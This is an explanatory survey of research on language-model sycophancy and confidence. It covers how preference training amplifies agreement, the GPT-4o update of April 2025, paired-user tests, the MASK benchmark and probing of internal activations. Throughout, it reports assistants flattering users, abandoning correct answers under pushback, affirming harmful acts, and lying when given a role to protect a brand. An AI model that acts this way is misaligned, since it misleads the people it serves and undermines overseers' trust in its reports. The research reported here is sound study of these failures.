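The same kind of training seems to make models too sure of facts but not sure enough about the future. This may be because human raters can check a fact but not a forecast. A firm, correct answer to a factual question looks good to them, and so does a careful 60% forecast with a list of risks, but a 90% forecast may look reckless when nobody knows the outcome. Training on questions that have already resolved would judge forecasts by actual outcomes instead of raters' preferences, though only for the kinds of questions that resolve.

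The evidence on raters' preferences doesn't support this explanation well. Leng and colleagues found that one reward model almost always rated a reply higher when it included a high confidence score than when it included a low one. If the same were true of forecasts, training would make them bolder. A direct test would give a reward model two explanations, identical except that one ends in 60% and the other in 85%, and record which it rates higher. Neither the Bridgewater nor the FutureSearch study included such a test.

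Differences in measurement explain part of the contrast between cautious forecasts and overconfident exam answers. Many findings of overconfidence on exams rely on the probabilities a model assigns to the answer letters, which post-training can push toward 100% whatever the model's estimate. A forecast is a number the model writes down, so the same pressure doesn't push it toward 100%. But post-trained models were also overconfident on exams when researchers asked them for percentages, so measurement can't be the whole explanation.

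A simpler possibility is that a model's stated confidence changes too little from one question to another. Suppose a model says it is about 75% sure of nearly everything. On obscure trivia questions, where it is right 40% of the time, it is overconfident by 35 points. On forecasts where it has read the news and picks the right side 90% of the time, it is underconfident by 15 points. Both errors come from the same lack of variation, so no separate pressure toward caution is needed to explain the underconfidence. Zhang and colleagues' finding that many models give nearly every answer a similar rating fits this account.

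In a small experiment that points the same way, Alur and colleagues ran the AIA Forecaster on live prediction markets with and without its search tool. On the 64 markets that closed during the test, it scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without (lower is better). Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, so the system without search must have been confidently wrong on many questions. Some of the error may come from the final step of the pipeline, which pushes forecasts away from 50% however much the agents have found.

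## Agreement with the user and withheld opinions

When the bakery owner asks an assistant about her second shop, her message shows that the plan is her own and that she hopes it will work. Neither fact much affects the shop's chances, but both can change the reply. A change toward what she wants to hear is sycophancy. Because the plan may be good, agreement alone doesn't show sycophancy, and researchers also have to show that the agreement was unwarranted or that a different user would have received a different answer.

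### How training comes to reward agreement

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), by Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, gave the first systematic account of sycophancy in commercial assistants. The researchers first studied which replies human raters prefer, using 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data in which a person had marked the better reply. GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful and which better matched the user's views. A statistical model trained to predict the rater's choice from these labels was right on 71.3% of new pairs. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, though no single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful replies.

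A reward model trained on such choices learns both preferences, and they conflict when the user is wrong. Sharma and colleagues tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the agreeing reply, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the agreeing reply higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers also chose the explained correction less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These workers did not hold the misconceptions themselves and could not look anything up. The agreeing replies did not flatter them, so they must have found a well-written falsehood convincing.

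Training can then turn a small preference for agreement into a large one. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows how, starting from the same ideal solution that Li and Liu use for reinforcement learning. If raters choose an agreeing reply over a correcting one 55% of the time, the reward model scores the agreeing reply only 0.2 points higher. But as with preference collapse, training amplifies this small gap, multiplying the odds of agreement by exp(0.2/β), which grows quickly as β shrinks.

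| Agreement with a false claim before training | After training with β = 1 | After training with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 34% | 76% |
| 1% | 1.2% | 7% |

A model that almost never accepts a claim has little agreement to amplify. Agreement increases most where the model was already unsure, as it is with many requests for advice.

Real replies don't all score the same, which complicates the result. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 95% of agreeing replies score 0 and the other 5%, which are unusually charming, score 5. Corrections score higher on average (1 against 0.25). With β at 10, training lowers a 30% rate of agreement slightly, to 29%. With β at 1, the few charming replies raise the rate to 57%, although a developer who checked only the average scores would expect training to reduce sycophancy.

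Shapira and colleagues used public reward models to score replies to factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic on the questions where agreement had scored higher, and more truthful on the rest.

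### How strong the raters' preference is

In the Meta study *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) dispute the idea that raters generally like to be agreed with. They graded replies in three human preference datasets on a scale from strong challenge to explicit validation, then compared each preferred reply with the alternative.

| Collection | Preferred reply more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Preferred reply less agreeable |
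|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's crowd workers) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena (votes by users of a public site) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Much of this preference was for agreement with users who were right. When the user's factual claim was valid, the preferred reply was the more agreeable one about 14 percentage points more often than it was the less agreeable one, in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. When the claim was wrong, results varied by dataset. For mistaken claims about morals or relationships, the difference was 23 points in favour of agreement in Chatbot Arena and 2 points against it in Community Alignment.

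These results weaken the simplest explanation, that people like flattery and models learn to provide it. They are compatible with the amplification account, which needs only a small preference for agreement. Excluding ties, raters preferred the more agreeable reply in about 59% of HH-RLHF pairs, compared with 55% in the worked example. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also point out that a reward model trained mostly on users who were right may learn to reward agreement in general. They audited the data without training a model on it, so they can't show whether this happens.

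Developers now get the reward from language models that judge replies against written criteria, as well as from human raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. They didn't mention sycophancy, but some of the criteria rewarded it anyway. One criterion for social harmony favoured replies that avoid contentious corrections, even when the user has the facts wrong. For each value, the researchers trained two versions of a small Llama model for 1,000 steps, one with a judge that emphasized the value and one with a judge that favoured its opposite. The first version agreed inappropriately more often for all 20 values, averaging 39.9% against 36.9% for the second. The effect is small, and the researchers had picked values likely to produce it. Twenty values chosen at random had mixed effects.

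Preference training is probably not the only cause of sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began, which suggests that earlier training stages contributed. Some forms of sycophancy increased during reinforcement learning, but two forms decreased when the researchers used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 replies. Evidence on base models also conflicts. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes an early study that found sycophancy in models that had only been pretrained, and a later check that did not find it in OpenAI's base models.

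### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI reported that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them toward impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training behind the April update. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI combines several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

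Before OpenAI released the update, some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off. But automated tests looked good, users in a small trial liked the model, and OpenAI's launch checks included no test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, so user approval helped to hide a problem it had helped to cause.

OpenAI called this explanation an early assessment, and because the company had changed several things at once, the episode doesn't show how much the thumbs-up signal contributed. Late on the Sunday after the release, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, to reduce much of the harm while it prepared to restore the old version. If the new instructions worked as intended, the updated model could still give less sycophantic replies, so the update had changed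 its default behavior more than its ability.

OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, traces part of the problem to ChatGPT's default personality. OpenAI had designed it to be useful, supportive and respectful, and concluded that each of these qualities can have side effects. It added that a single default can't suit all 500 million people who were using ChatGPT every week.

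### One question, two users

Asking the same question on behalf of two different users can expose sycophancy even when nobody knows the right answer. If the users differ only in ways irrelevant to the question but get different answers, at least one answer is not the model's best judgment.

Sharma and colleagues ran four tests of this kind on five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta:

- They asked for comments on a poem, an argument or a mathematics solution, and added that the user liked it, disliked it, had written it or had not written it. Comments became more positive when the user liked or had written the text and more negative when the user disliked it.
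- They asked a factual question and then replied that they didn't think the answer was right. The assistants often abandoned correct answers, including ones they had said they were highly confident in. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.
- They added a tentative opinion to a question. A wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2.
- They asked for an analysis of a famous poem but named the wrong poet. The assistants often repeated the error, although they could name the right poet when asked.

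The test with the user's own poem is the clearest of the four because a poem's quality doesn't depend on whether the user wrote it. A user who doubts an answer, by contrast, may know something the assistant doesn't, so the assistant has some reason to reconsider.

One way to test for sycophancy is to give an assistant each side of a moral dispute in separate conversations. Suppose the bakery owner and her business partner quarrel over money, and each asks an assistant who was at fault. An assistant that clears both has based its verdict on who was asking. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) describes this as the clearest sign of excessive accommodation, because favouring both sides requires inconsistent moral judgments. The test is part of ELEPHANT, a set of measures whose first version appeared in *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues,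 2025). A later version covered 11 models, which affirmed whichever side the user took in 48% of moral conflicts, according to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. The test requires disputes in which somebody was at fault, since otherwise clearing both sides could be fair. Each side will also leave out different facts, so some of the 48% may come from incomplete stories.

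ELEPHANT defines sycophancy as excessive protection of a person's "face", the positive self-image that people try to maintain around others, and counts vague wording as one form of it. Across eight models, the paper's first version found indirect language in 87% of replies to requests for personal advice, compared with 20% of human replies. The models accepted the user's framing in 90% of replies, compared with 60% for humans. Some of the hedging in assistants' advice may therefore reflect politeness rather than uncertainty.

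### What happens when people ask about their own conduct

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) compared 11 models with human advisers. The models affirmed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. The study also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models affirmed their actions in 51% of cases. For another 6,560 statements about harmful acts such as deception and forgery, the average rate was 47%.

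These rates leave out replies that neither clearly affirmed the user nor clearly declined to. For the harmful statements, the median model gave an explicit verdict in only 1,432 of 6,560 cases, so a rate of 47% means it clearly affirmed about one harmful act in ten. The Reddit verdicts are also only the opinion of one mostly American crowd. Neither point explains why the models were so much more approving than the human advisers.

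The other half of the study measured the effect of sycophancy on people, in three experiments with 2,405 participants. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it over eight rounds with a model set up to be either sycophantic or not. People who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the two experiments with written scenarios. Telling people that the advice came from an AI, or making its tone less friendly, did not significantly change these effects.

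Participants nevertheless liked the flattering advice more. They trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the same study, reports that they rated its replies about 9% higher in quality. Training on those ratings would make the model more sycophantic.

The Meta audit found only a weak preference for agreement overall, but its results are consistent with those of Cheng and colleagues. In Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own questions, the preference was strongest on mistaken claims about morals and relationships, which is close to what Cheng and colleagues tested. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies, because that person is more likely to share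 the mistake. They have not tested this, but ChatGPT's thumbs-up button does collect ratings from the person who wrote the prompt.

It is less clear whether sycophancy changes what people later do. Cheng and colleagues measured people's intentions right after the conversation. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), chatbots that researchers deliberately made more sycophantic did not polarize people's choices.

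### What an assistant knows about its user

Many assistants now keep a profile of the user or draw on earlier conversations, which gives the model more information about what the user would like to hear. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested the effect on 14 models with 3,298 messages, each written for an invented person and containing a claim. They labelled every claim in advance, for example as invalid or contested, so that an automated grader could judge whether agreement was appropriate. They then counted how often each model failed to challenge a claim when it should have. The grader agreed with human judges on about 92% of examples.

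| What came before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| A one-paragraph profile of the person | +7.0 points |
| The profile, then a long conversation in which that person took part | +3.5 points |
| The profile, then a long conversation about science and mathematics | +2.4 points |
| A long personal conversation, no profile | +1.7 to +2.6 points |
| A long conversation about science and mathematics, no profile | −1.5 points |

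The user's profile increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by between 0.3 points (Claude Opus 4.6) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o mini). A profile of someone else made little difference. The people and profiles were invented, so the figures don't show how much memory affects real users, whose profiles may be less complete.

The way a person asked mattered more than the profile. When the message suggested that the user didn't want to hear disagreement, the models agreed inappropriately 34% of the time on average, compared with 14% when the user seemed open to it.

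Most of these tests send messages to a model through a developer's programming interface. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* points out that companies commonly tune their consumer apps for warmth and rapport, which overlap with what ELEPHANT measures. Results from the programming interface may therefore not apply to the app the bakery owner uses.

### Where a line of reasoning tilts

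In a model that reasons before it answers, researchers can look for the point in the reasoning where the model adopts the user's view. *Sycophantic Anchors* (Duszenko, 2026) looked for this point in four small open models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. It used only school science exam questions that a model answered correctly in more than half of ten neutral attempts. Each question then came at the end of a conversation in which the user shared personal worries and suggested a wrong answer. The wrong suggestion without the conversation did not reliably mislead the models.

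To test a sentence in the reasoning, Duszenko had the model finish its answer 20 times from just before the sentence and 20 times from just after it:

importance = share correct without the sentence − share correct with it

A sentence is a sycophantic anchor if its importance is at least 0.5. For example, if 16 of 20 runs reach the right answer without the sentence and only 5 of 20 do with it, its importance is 0.8 − 0.25 = 0.55.

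In one example, the user asks what happens where tectonic plates meet, mentions that a tsunami destroyed a grandmother's village, and suggests tidal waves and sedimentation as the answer. The model at first favours the right answer, earthquakes and volcanoes. Its fifth sentence refers to the tsunami and leans toward the user's answer, and the model favours that wrong answer from then on.

Duszenko examined one of the models, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, in detail. It gave in to the user in 101 of 509 conversations. Of the answers that gave in, 87% contained at least one sentence whose presence changed the rate of correct answers by 50 percentage points or more, compared with 13% of the correct answers. In the answers that gave in, these sentences, called sycophantic anchors, tended to come between 5% and 15% of the way through the reasoning. The most common type (41%) was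 a plausible but false argument for the user's answer. A user who read the reasoning would see what looked like an explanation of the answer, but the model had produced it after it started leaning toward the user's suggestion.

Duszenko describes sycophantic anchors as sentences that commit the model to agreement, but his counts suggest that the model wavers more than that. He found 1,462 anchors, and his percentages imply that they fall in at most about 140 conversations, an average of at least about ten each. Every anchor lowers accuracy by at least 50 points, which can happen that many times only if accuracy recovers in between. Some of the swings are also due to chance, since there are 20 runs on each side of a sentence.

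The experiment is good evidence that the model had a judgment and lost it, because it could answer the question in a neutral setting and often reached the right answer when it restarted from an earlier point. Classifiers that read the model's internal activations did little better than chance at the end of the user's message and improved as the reasoning went on, which suggests that the bias toward the user's view develops while the model writes. These results come from small models answering multiple-choice questions, whereas advice about a bakery has no correct option to compare with.

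### Candour under pressure

In the tsunami example, the model's reasoning led it to the wrong answer, so it had no better answer to report. A lack of candour is a different failure, in which a model reaches one judgment but states another. The MASK benchmark tests for this by comparing the answer a model gives when asked neutrally, which is taken as its belief, with the answer it gives under pressure. The pressure usually comes from the model's assigned role and the interests that go with it, and often has nothing to do with the user's opinions.

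Suppose a manufacturer uses an assistant to answer customers and instructs it to protect the brand. The bakery owner asks whether the company has recalled a certain oven. MASK would compare the model's answer without an assigned role, its answer to the owner, and the truth.

| Neutral answer | Answer to the customer | Truth | Honest? | Accurate belief? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | Recalled | Recalled | Yes | Yes |
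| Recalled | Not recalled | Recalled | No | Yes |
| Recalled | Not recalled | Not recalled | No | No |
| Not recalled | Not recalled | Recalled | Yes | No |

In the third row a dishonest model gives the customer a true answer, and in the fourth an honest model gives her a false one. A test of factual accuracy would pass the third model and fail the fourth. The MASK paper reported in 2025 that leading models often lied under this kind of pressure, and that larger models had more accurate beliefs but were not more honest. MASK also separates lying from evasion. An assistant that tells the customer to check the safety notices has not lied, although it has not helped her much.

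The method depends on a stable neutral answer. It works for whether an oven has been recalled, but a model may have no settled view on whether the owner should borrow against her house, and its neutral answers may change with the wording. In that case, the model has no belief that its advice could contradict.

### Opinions an assistant may keep to itself

Developers have written rules on both problems. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models not to change their position solely to agree with a user. The facts in an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question, and a model should act as a firm sounding board when commenting on somebody's work. The paired tests check almost exactly these requirements. On moral and political questions, models should by default describe the main positions fairly without taking one, except where the wrong is clear, as with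 slavery.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude has a similar default. Claude should generally not volunteer opinions on divisive political and social questions such as abortion, and if asked directly, it may decline to give its view while acknowledging that it has one. But Anthropic also rules out false balance and deliberate vagueness. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should plainly state what it shows, even if the answer is unwelcome.

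Both documents therefore allow an assistant to withhold an opinion openly, but not to make a factual judgment vague to please someone. They describe how the companies want their models to behave, but a model can depart far from that, as the GPT-4o update did. OpenAI's rules already discouraged sycophancy when it released the update.

The best argument for withholding opinions is that an assistant with hundreds of millions of users would give the same view on abortion to everyone who asked, whereas a columnist is one voice among many. A small change in training could also alter that view for everyone at once. A second argument is that the assistant may not have a stable opinion. If it gives the bakery owner one verdict and her partner the opposite one, withholding both is more honest than presenting either as its considered view.

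Neither argument covers the owner's question about her second shop. Her disagreement with a sceptical friend would be about rents and customers, and the outcome will settle it. An assistant that replies that there are many perspectives does not protect anyone's political independence, and it leaves her without a useful judgment. The distinction depends on whether people disagree because of their values or because of the evidence. Many questions involve both. How strictly a government should regulate a new technology depends partly on how much people value safety over growth, and partly on forecasts that an assistant could give. The assistant can give those forecasts without taking a side on the values.

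An assistant that withholds its opinions must also do so equally for all users. One that declines to discuss a tax proposal with the proposal's opponents but agrees with its supporters is sycophantic. Detecting this requires asking the question from both sides, because a single refusal looks the same whether it comes from a principle or from the user's apparent views.

### Whether sycophancy is falling

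Developers report progress in reducing sycophancy. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process. In the GPT-5 system card (August 2025), which describes the model's safety tests, it reported a sycophancy rate less than half that of GPT-4o. Companies calculate such figures from their own test conversations, so the figures can show change between one company's models but can't be compared across companies.

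Independent tests give mixed results on whether sycophancy has fallen, depending on what they count. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* compared models by release date and found no decline on its measure. Every model gave more considerations for the user's position than against it. The first few models were moderately less sycophantic than later ones, and the slight upward trend since 2024 is not statistically significant.

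Models differ widely in how often they fail to challenge a claim that needs correcting. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models without a user profile and found rates from 0.18% to 47.88%, with some Claude models close to zero. Some developers have therefore almost eliminated this kind of agreement in replies to single messages, but a model that corrects a false claim can still present a one-sided case for a plan. The high rates that Cheng and colleagues published in 2026 come from older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, and are a poor guide to the newest ones.

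*FIGS* (2026) tests eight models in use in autumn 2026, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in multi-turn conversations. The models were still often sycophantic under ordinary instructions. Telling them to put accuracy first reduced the sycophancy, so part of the problem is still a gap between what a model does by default and what it can do.

The instruction also made the models colder. *FIGS* includes 110 conversations in which the user deserves support, and with ordinary instructions seven of the eight models failed on no more than 5.5% of them. With the accuracy instruction the failure rate rose for all eight. The increase was statistically significant for five of them:

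| Model | Ordinary instructions | Accuracy first |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.8% | 12.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.9% | 15.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 25.5% |
| Grok 4.6 | 26.4% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5.5% | 41.8% |

The accuracy instruction seems to have made the models less agreeable to everyone, whereas a model with good judgment about its users would correct the mistaken ones and support those who deserve it. A bakery owner who tells her assistant to be brutally honest may get a harsher reply whether her plan is good or bad.

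## What a model's internal activations show

When an assistant writes that the bakery owner's plan "could well succeed", its network computes more than the reply shows. Each token passes through a few dozen layers, and each layer represents it as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. Anyone with the model's weights can record these numbers and check whether they contain information that the reply leaves out. The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier that predicts one property from the activations.

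### How a probe works

Suppose researchers want to know whether a model's activations distinguish right answers from wrong ones. They go through four steps:

1. They collect questions with candidate answers that they have already marked right or wrong.
2. They run the model on each question and answer, and record the activations at one layer, often at the last token.
3. They fit a weight for each number in the list, so that the weighted sum tends to be high for right answers and low for wrong ones.
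4. They score the probe on questions that were not in its training set.

The probe turns the weighted sum into a probability with the sigmoid function that Platt scaling also uses:

probability that the answer is right = sigmoid(*w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*)

Each *h* is an activation, each *w* is its weight, and *b* is a constant. For example, if a toy network's three activations are 2, −1 and 0.5, their weights are 0.8, 0.4 and −0.6, and *b* is −0.2, then the sum is 0.7 and the probability is 67%. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the probe's probability rises as the activations move in that direction.

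A good score on new questions shows that the activations contain information about correctness, in a form that a weighted sum can pick out. It doesn't show that the model uses this information when it writes. The labels told the probe what to look for, and the network may compute the same quantity as a by-product and ignore it. To test for use, researchers have to intervene. In activation steering, they add a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model writes, and see whether its behaviour changes:

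new activations = old activations + α × direction

The two tests can give very different results. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) asked two small assistants questions built around popular misconceptions, then replied, "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" Gemma 3 4B abandoned 40.7% of its correct answers. They trained probes to distinguish conversations in which a model gave in from those in which it held firm. A probe on Gemma's residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to, was 99.6% accurate. They then used the probes' directions to steer the models away from giving in.

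| Steering | Gemma 3 4B: correct answers abandoned | Llama 3.2 3B: correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Random direction in the attention heads | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| Probe's direction in the residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |
| Probes' directions in selected attention heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |

Steering along the direction from the nearly perfect residual-stream probe did not help Gemma, and a similar direction worked no better than a random one for Llama. Steering helped only in certain attention heads, the components that move information from earlier tokens to later ones. In Gemma, these heads attended mainly to the user's disagreement and the model's own apology. The residual-stream probe's high accuracy may come partly from wording, since a conversation that contains "my apologies" is easy to tell from one that doesn't.

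### Hidden knowledge of facts

A probe can test whether a model has a better answer than the one it gives, if there is a fair way to compare the two. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) proposed one for simple facts in *Inside-Out*. They collect many candidate answers to a question and pair every right answer with every wrong one. The model's knowledge of the fact is the share of pairs in which the right answer scores higher. External scores come from the probabilities the model gives to tokens, and internal scores come from its activations. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal score ranks the answers better than any external score does, by a statistically significant margin.

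One test question asks which company produces the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. The table shows three scores for each of six candidate answers from Gemma 2 9B. The first is the probability that the model would write the answer, the second is the probability of "true" when the model is asked whether the answer is correct, and the third is the probe's score.

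| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of "true" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

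The model would answer "BMW" about three times in four, but the probe ranks both correct answers highest, so by the definition the model knows this fact perfectly. The definition requires only a correct ranking and doesn't measure calibration. In this case, the probe gives even the best answer less than a 50% chance of being right.

Gekhman and colleagues tested three assistants with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. They used about 1,700 questions that asked who a person is married to, which company makes a product, which label a musician records for or who wrote a book. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers, had another model grade them, and added the correct answer if it was missing. They trained the probe on about 2,000 other questions, mostly ones that the model normally answered correctly.

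In all 12 combinations of model and type of fact, the probe ranked answers better than any of the three external scores. Its share of correctly ordered pairs was on average 40% higher, in relative terms, than that of the best external score. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama, because asking Llama whether each answer was true already worked well. Some knowledge that looks hidden when a model writes an answer can therefore be found by asking it to check an answer.

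On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it. Repeated sampling, the simplest way to elicit a better answer, can't recover such facts.

Using the probe to choose answers improved accuracy only slightly. The models' default answers were right 21.2% of the time, a majority vote over the 1,000 samples was right 22.0% of the time, and the sample with the highest probe score was right 23.7% of the time. When the researchers added correct answers that were missing from the samples, the probe's choices were right 32.0% of the time, but adding them requires already knowing the answer.

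Gekhman and colleagues point out that their probe ranks candidate answers to the same question, so a general sense that the question is hard doesn't help. This counts against the objection that such probes only detect when a model is unsure, not which answer is right. But their definition requires the probe to beat every possible external score, and they compare it with only three. The probe also learned from thousands of marked answers, while the external scores had no training. A classifier trained on the external scores would be a stronger comparison.

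### Accuracy and stated confidence

Knowing a fact is different from knowing how likely one's answer is to be right, and the second matters more to someone asking for advice. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) looked for both in base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. One probe used activations recorded before the model began to answer to predict how often it would solve a question in 50 attempts. Another predicted the confidence the model stated when asked only for a rating. In Qwen2.5 7B, the first probe explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy on new questions, and the second explained up to 85% of the variation in stated confidence.

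The two probes relied on different directions. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones, stayed below 0.04 at every layer. Two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are also almost at right angles, so this is roughly the result to expect if the model's stated confidence had nothing to do with its accuracy. Comparing ten directions for each quantity gave nearly the same separation as comparing random directions.

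When the model only rated its confidence, the direction that separated high from low confidence was weakly aligned with the direction that separated high from low accuracy (a similarity of up to 0.26). When one prompt asked it to rate its confidence and solve the problem, the similarity fell as low as −0.63, meaning the two directions were partly opposed.

Miao and Ungar call this the reasoning contamination effect, but their published prompt asks for the rating before the solution. They also took the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The instruction to do both tasks must therefore be enough to cause the change. The finding still supports asking for confidence separately from the solution, as Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' relabelling does.

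Stated confidence was easy to steer. On mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B stated an average confidence of 45%. Pushing its activations one way along the confidence direction lowered this to 18%, and pushing them equally far the other way raised it to 86%. Miao and Ungar used this to correct the model's stated confidence. The accuracy probe first estimates the model's chance of solving the problem. The researchers then look up how much steering makes the model state that number, and steer it by that amount while it gives its rating.

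| Model | Calibration error of stated confidence | After steering | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.9 points | 3.7 points | 4.0 times |
| Mistral 7B | 35.1 points | 3.3 points | 10.6 times |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 36.0 points | 10.7 points | 3.4 times |

The paper describes the reduction in expected calibration error (ECE) as four- to sevenfold, although its figures range from 3.4-fold to 10.6-fold. The improvement comes from the probe, which was trained on problems with known solutions and then rescaled on a validation set. Steering only makes the model state the probe's estimate, which the researchers could have reported directly.

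Miao and Ungar conclude that models are overconfident because they fail to use an internal signal of their accuracy when stating confidence, not because they lack knowledge. They suggest that post-training may leave this signal intact, because the confidence direction found in a base model also steers its post-trained version. Steering with it lowered the Llama assistant's average stated confidence from 88% to 11%. But the experiment transferred the direction for stated confidence, so it doesn't test whether the separate accuracy signal survives post-training.

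*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) reports results for one small assistant, Gemma 3 4B. When asked trivia questions and told to give an answer and a percentage confidence, the model gave near-maximum confidence 97.7% of the time. These percentages separated right from wrong answers barely better than guessing, with a discrimination score of 55%. Probes of the model's activations scored between 62% and 84%, depending on the layer and token. The post-trained model therefore contained a usable signal about its own correctness that its stated confidence mostly lacked.

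Training the model to state this signal in words was harder. Cacioli had the model answer 2,000 trivia questions ten times each, then trained it to state a confidence based on how many of the ten answers were right. His preregistered plan kept only questions the model usually got right, so nearly every training example gave a confidence of 95%. The discrimination score fell to 51%, and accuracy dropped from 57% to 50%.

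In an unplanned second attempt, Cacioli put the other questions back. Discrimination rose to 77%, while a control with shuffled confidence targets stayed at 50%. The trained model almost always said either 5% or 95%, and its accuracy was still about 7.5 points lower than before. Cacioli describes the result as the model putting its own consistency into words. But the training relied on counting right answers, which requires an answer key, so it also taught the model which kinds of questions it fails.

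### Whether internal confidence affects behaviour

A signal that researchers can read in a model might still have no influence on what the model does. Kumaran and colleagues tested this by steering Gemma 3 27B toward low or high confidence on questions it could decline to answer. It declined 28.2% of them without steering, 66.5% under the strongest steering toward low confidence, and 7.0% under the strongest steering toward high confidence. Accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2% under the low-confidence steering to 53.7% under the high-confidence steering, as one would expect from a model that attempts more questions it can't answer.

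The way the steering direction was built weakens this evidence. The researchers contrasted 25 questions on which the model strongly preferred its answer over declining with 25 on which the preference was weak. This direction may encode the choice between answering and declining, instead of a more general sense of being right. The researchers attribute 67% of the effect to probability moving from the option to decline toward the real answers. But the model declines when that option is the most probable one, so this shift is nearly the same as the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

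Low confidence in the first round predicted declining in the second, and this result avoids this circularity because the first round offered no way to decline. A separate verbal rating also predicted declining in all four models, even after controlling for the answer probabilities, although it was worse than those probabilities at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models' decisions therefore depended partly on the less accurate of the two signals.

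The study also found no hidden knowledge of correctness. A probe on Gemma 3 27B's activations, taken just before it answered, separated right from wrong answers with a score of 59%, compared with 62% for the ordinary answer probabilities. Gekhman and colleagues did find hidden knowledge, possibly because their probe read activations after a candidate answer and so could judge that answer, while Kumaran and colleagues read them before the model had committed to one. A model's activations may indicate whether an answer is correct once it appears in the text, but give little indication beforehand of whether the model will answer correctly.

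### What sycophancy probes find

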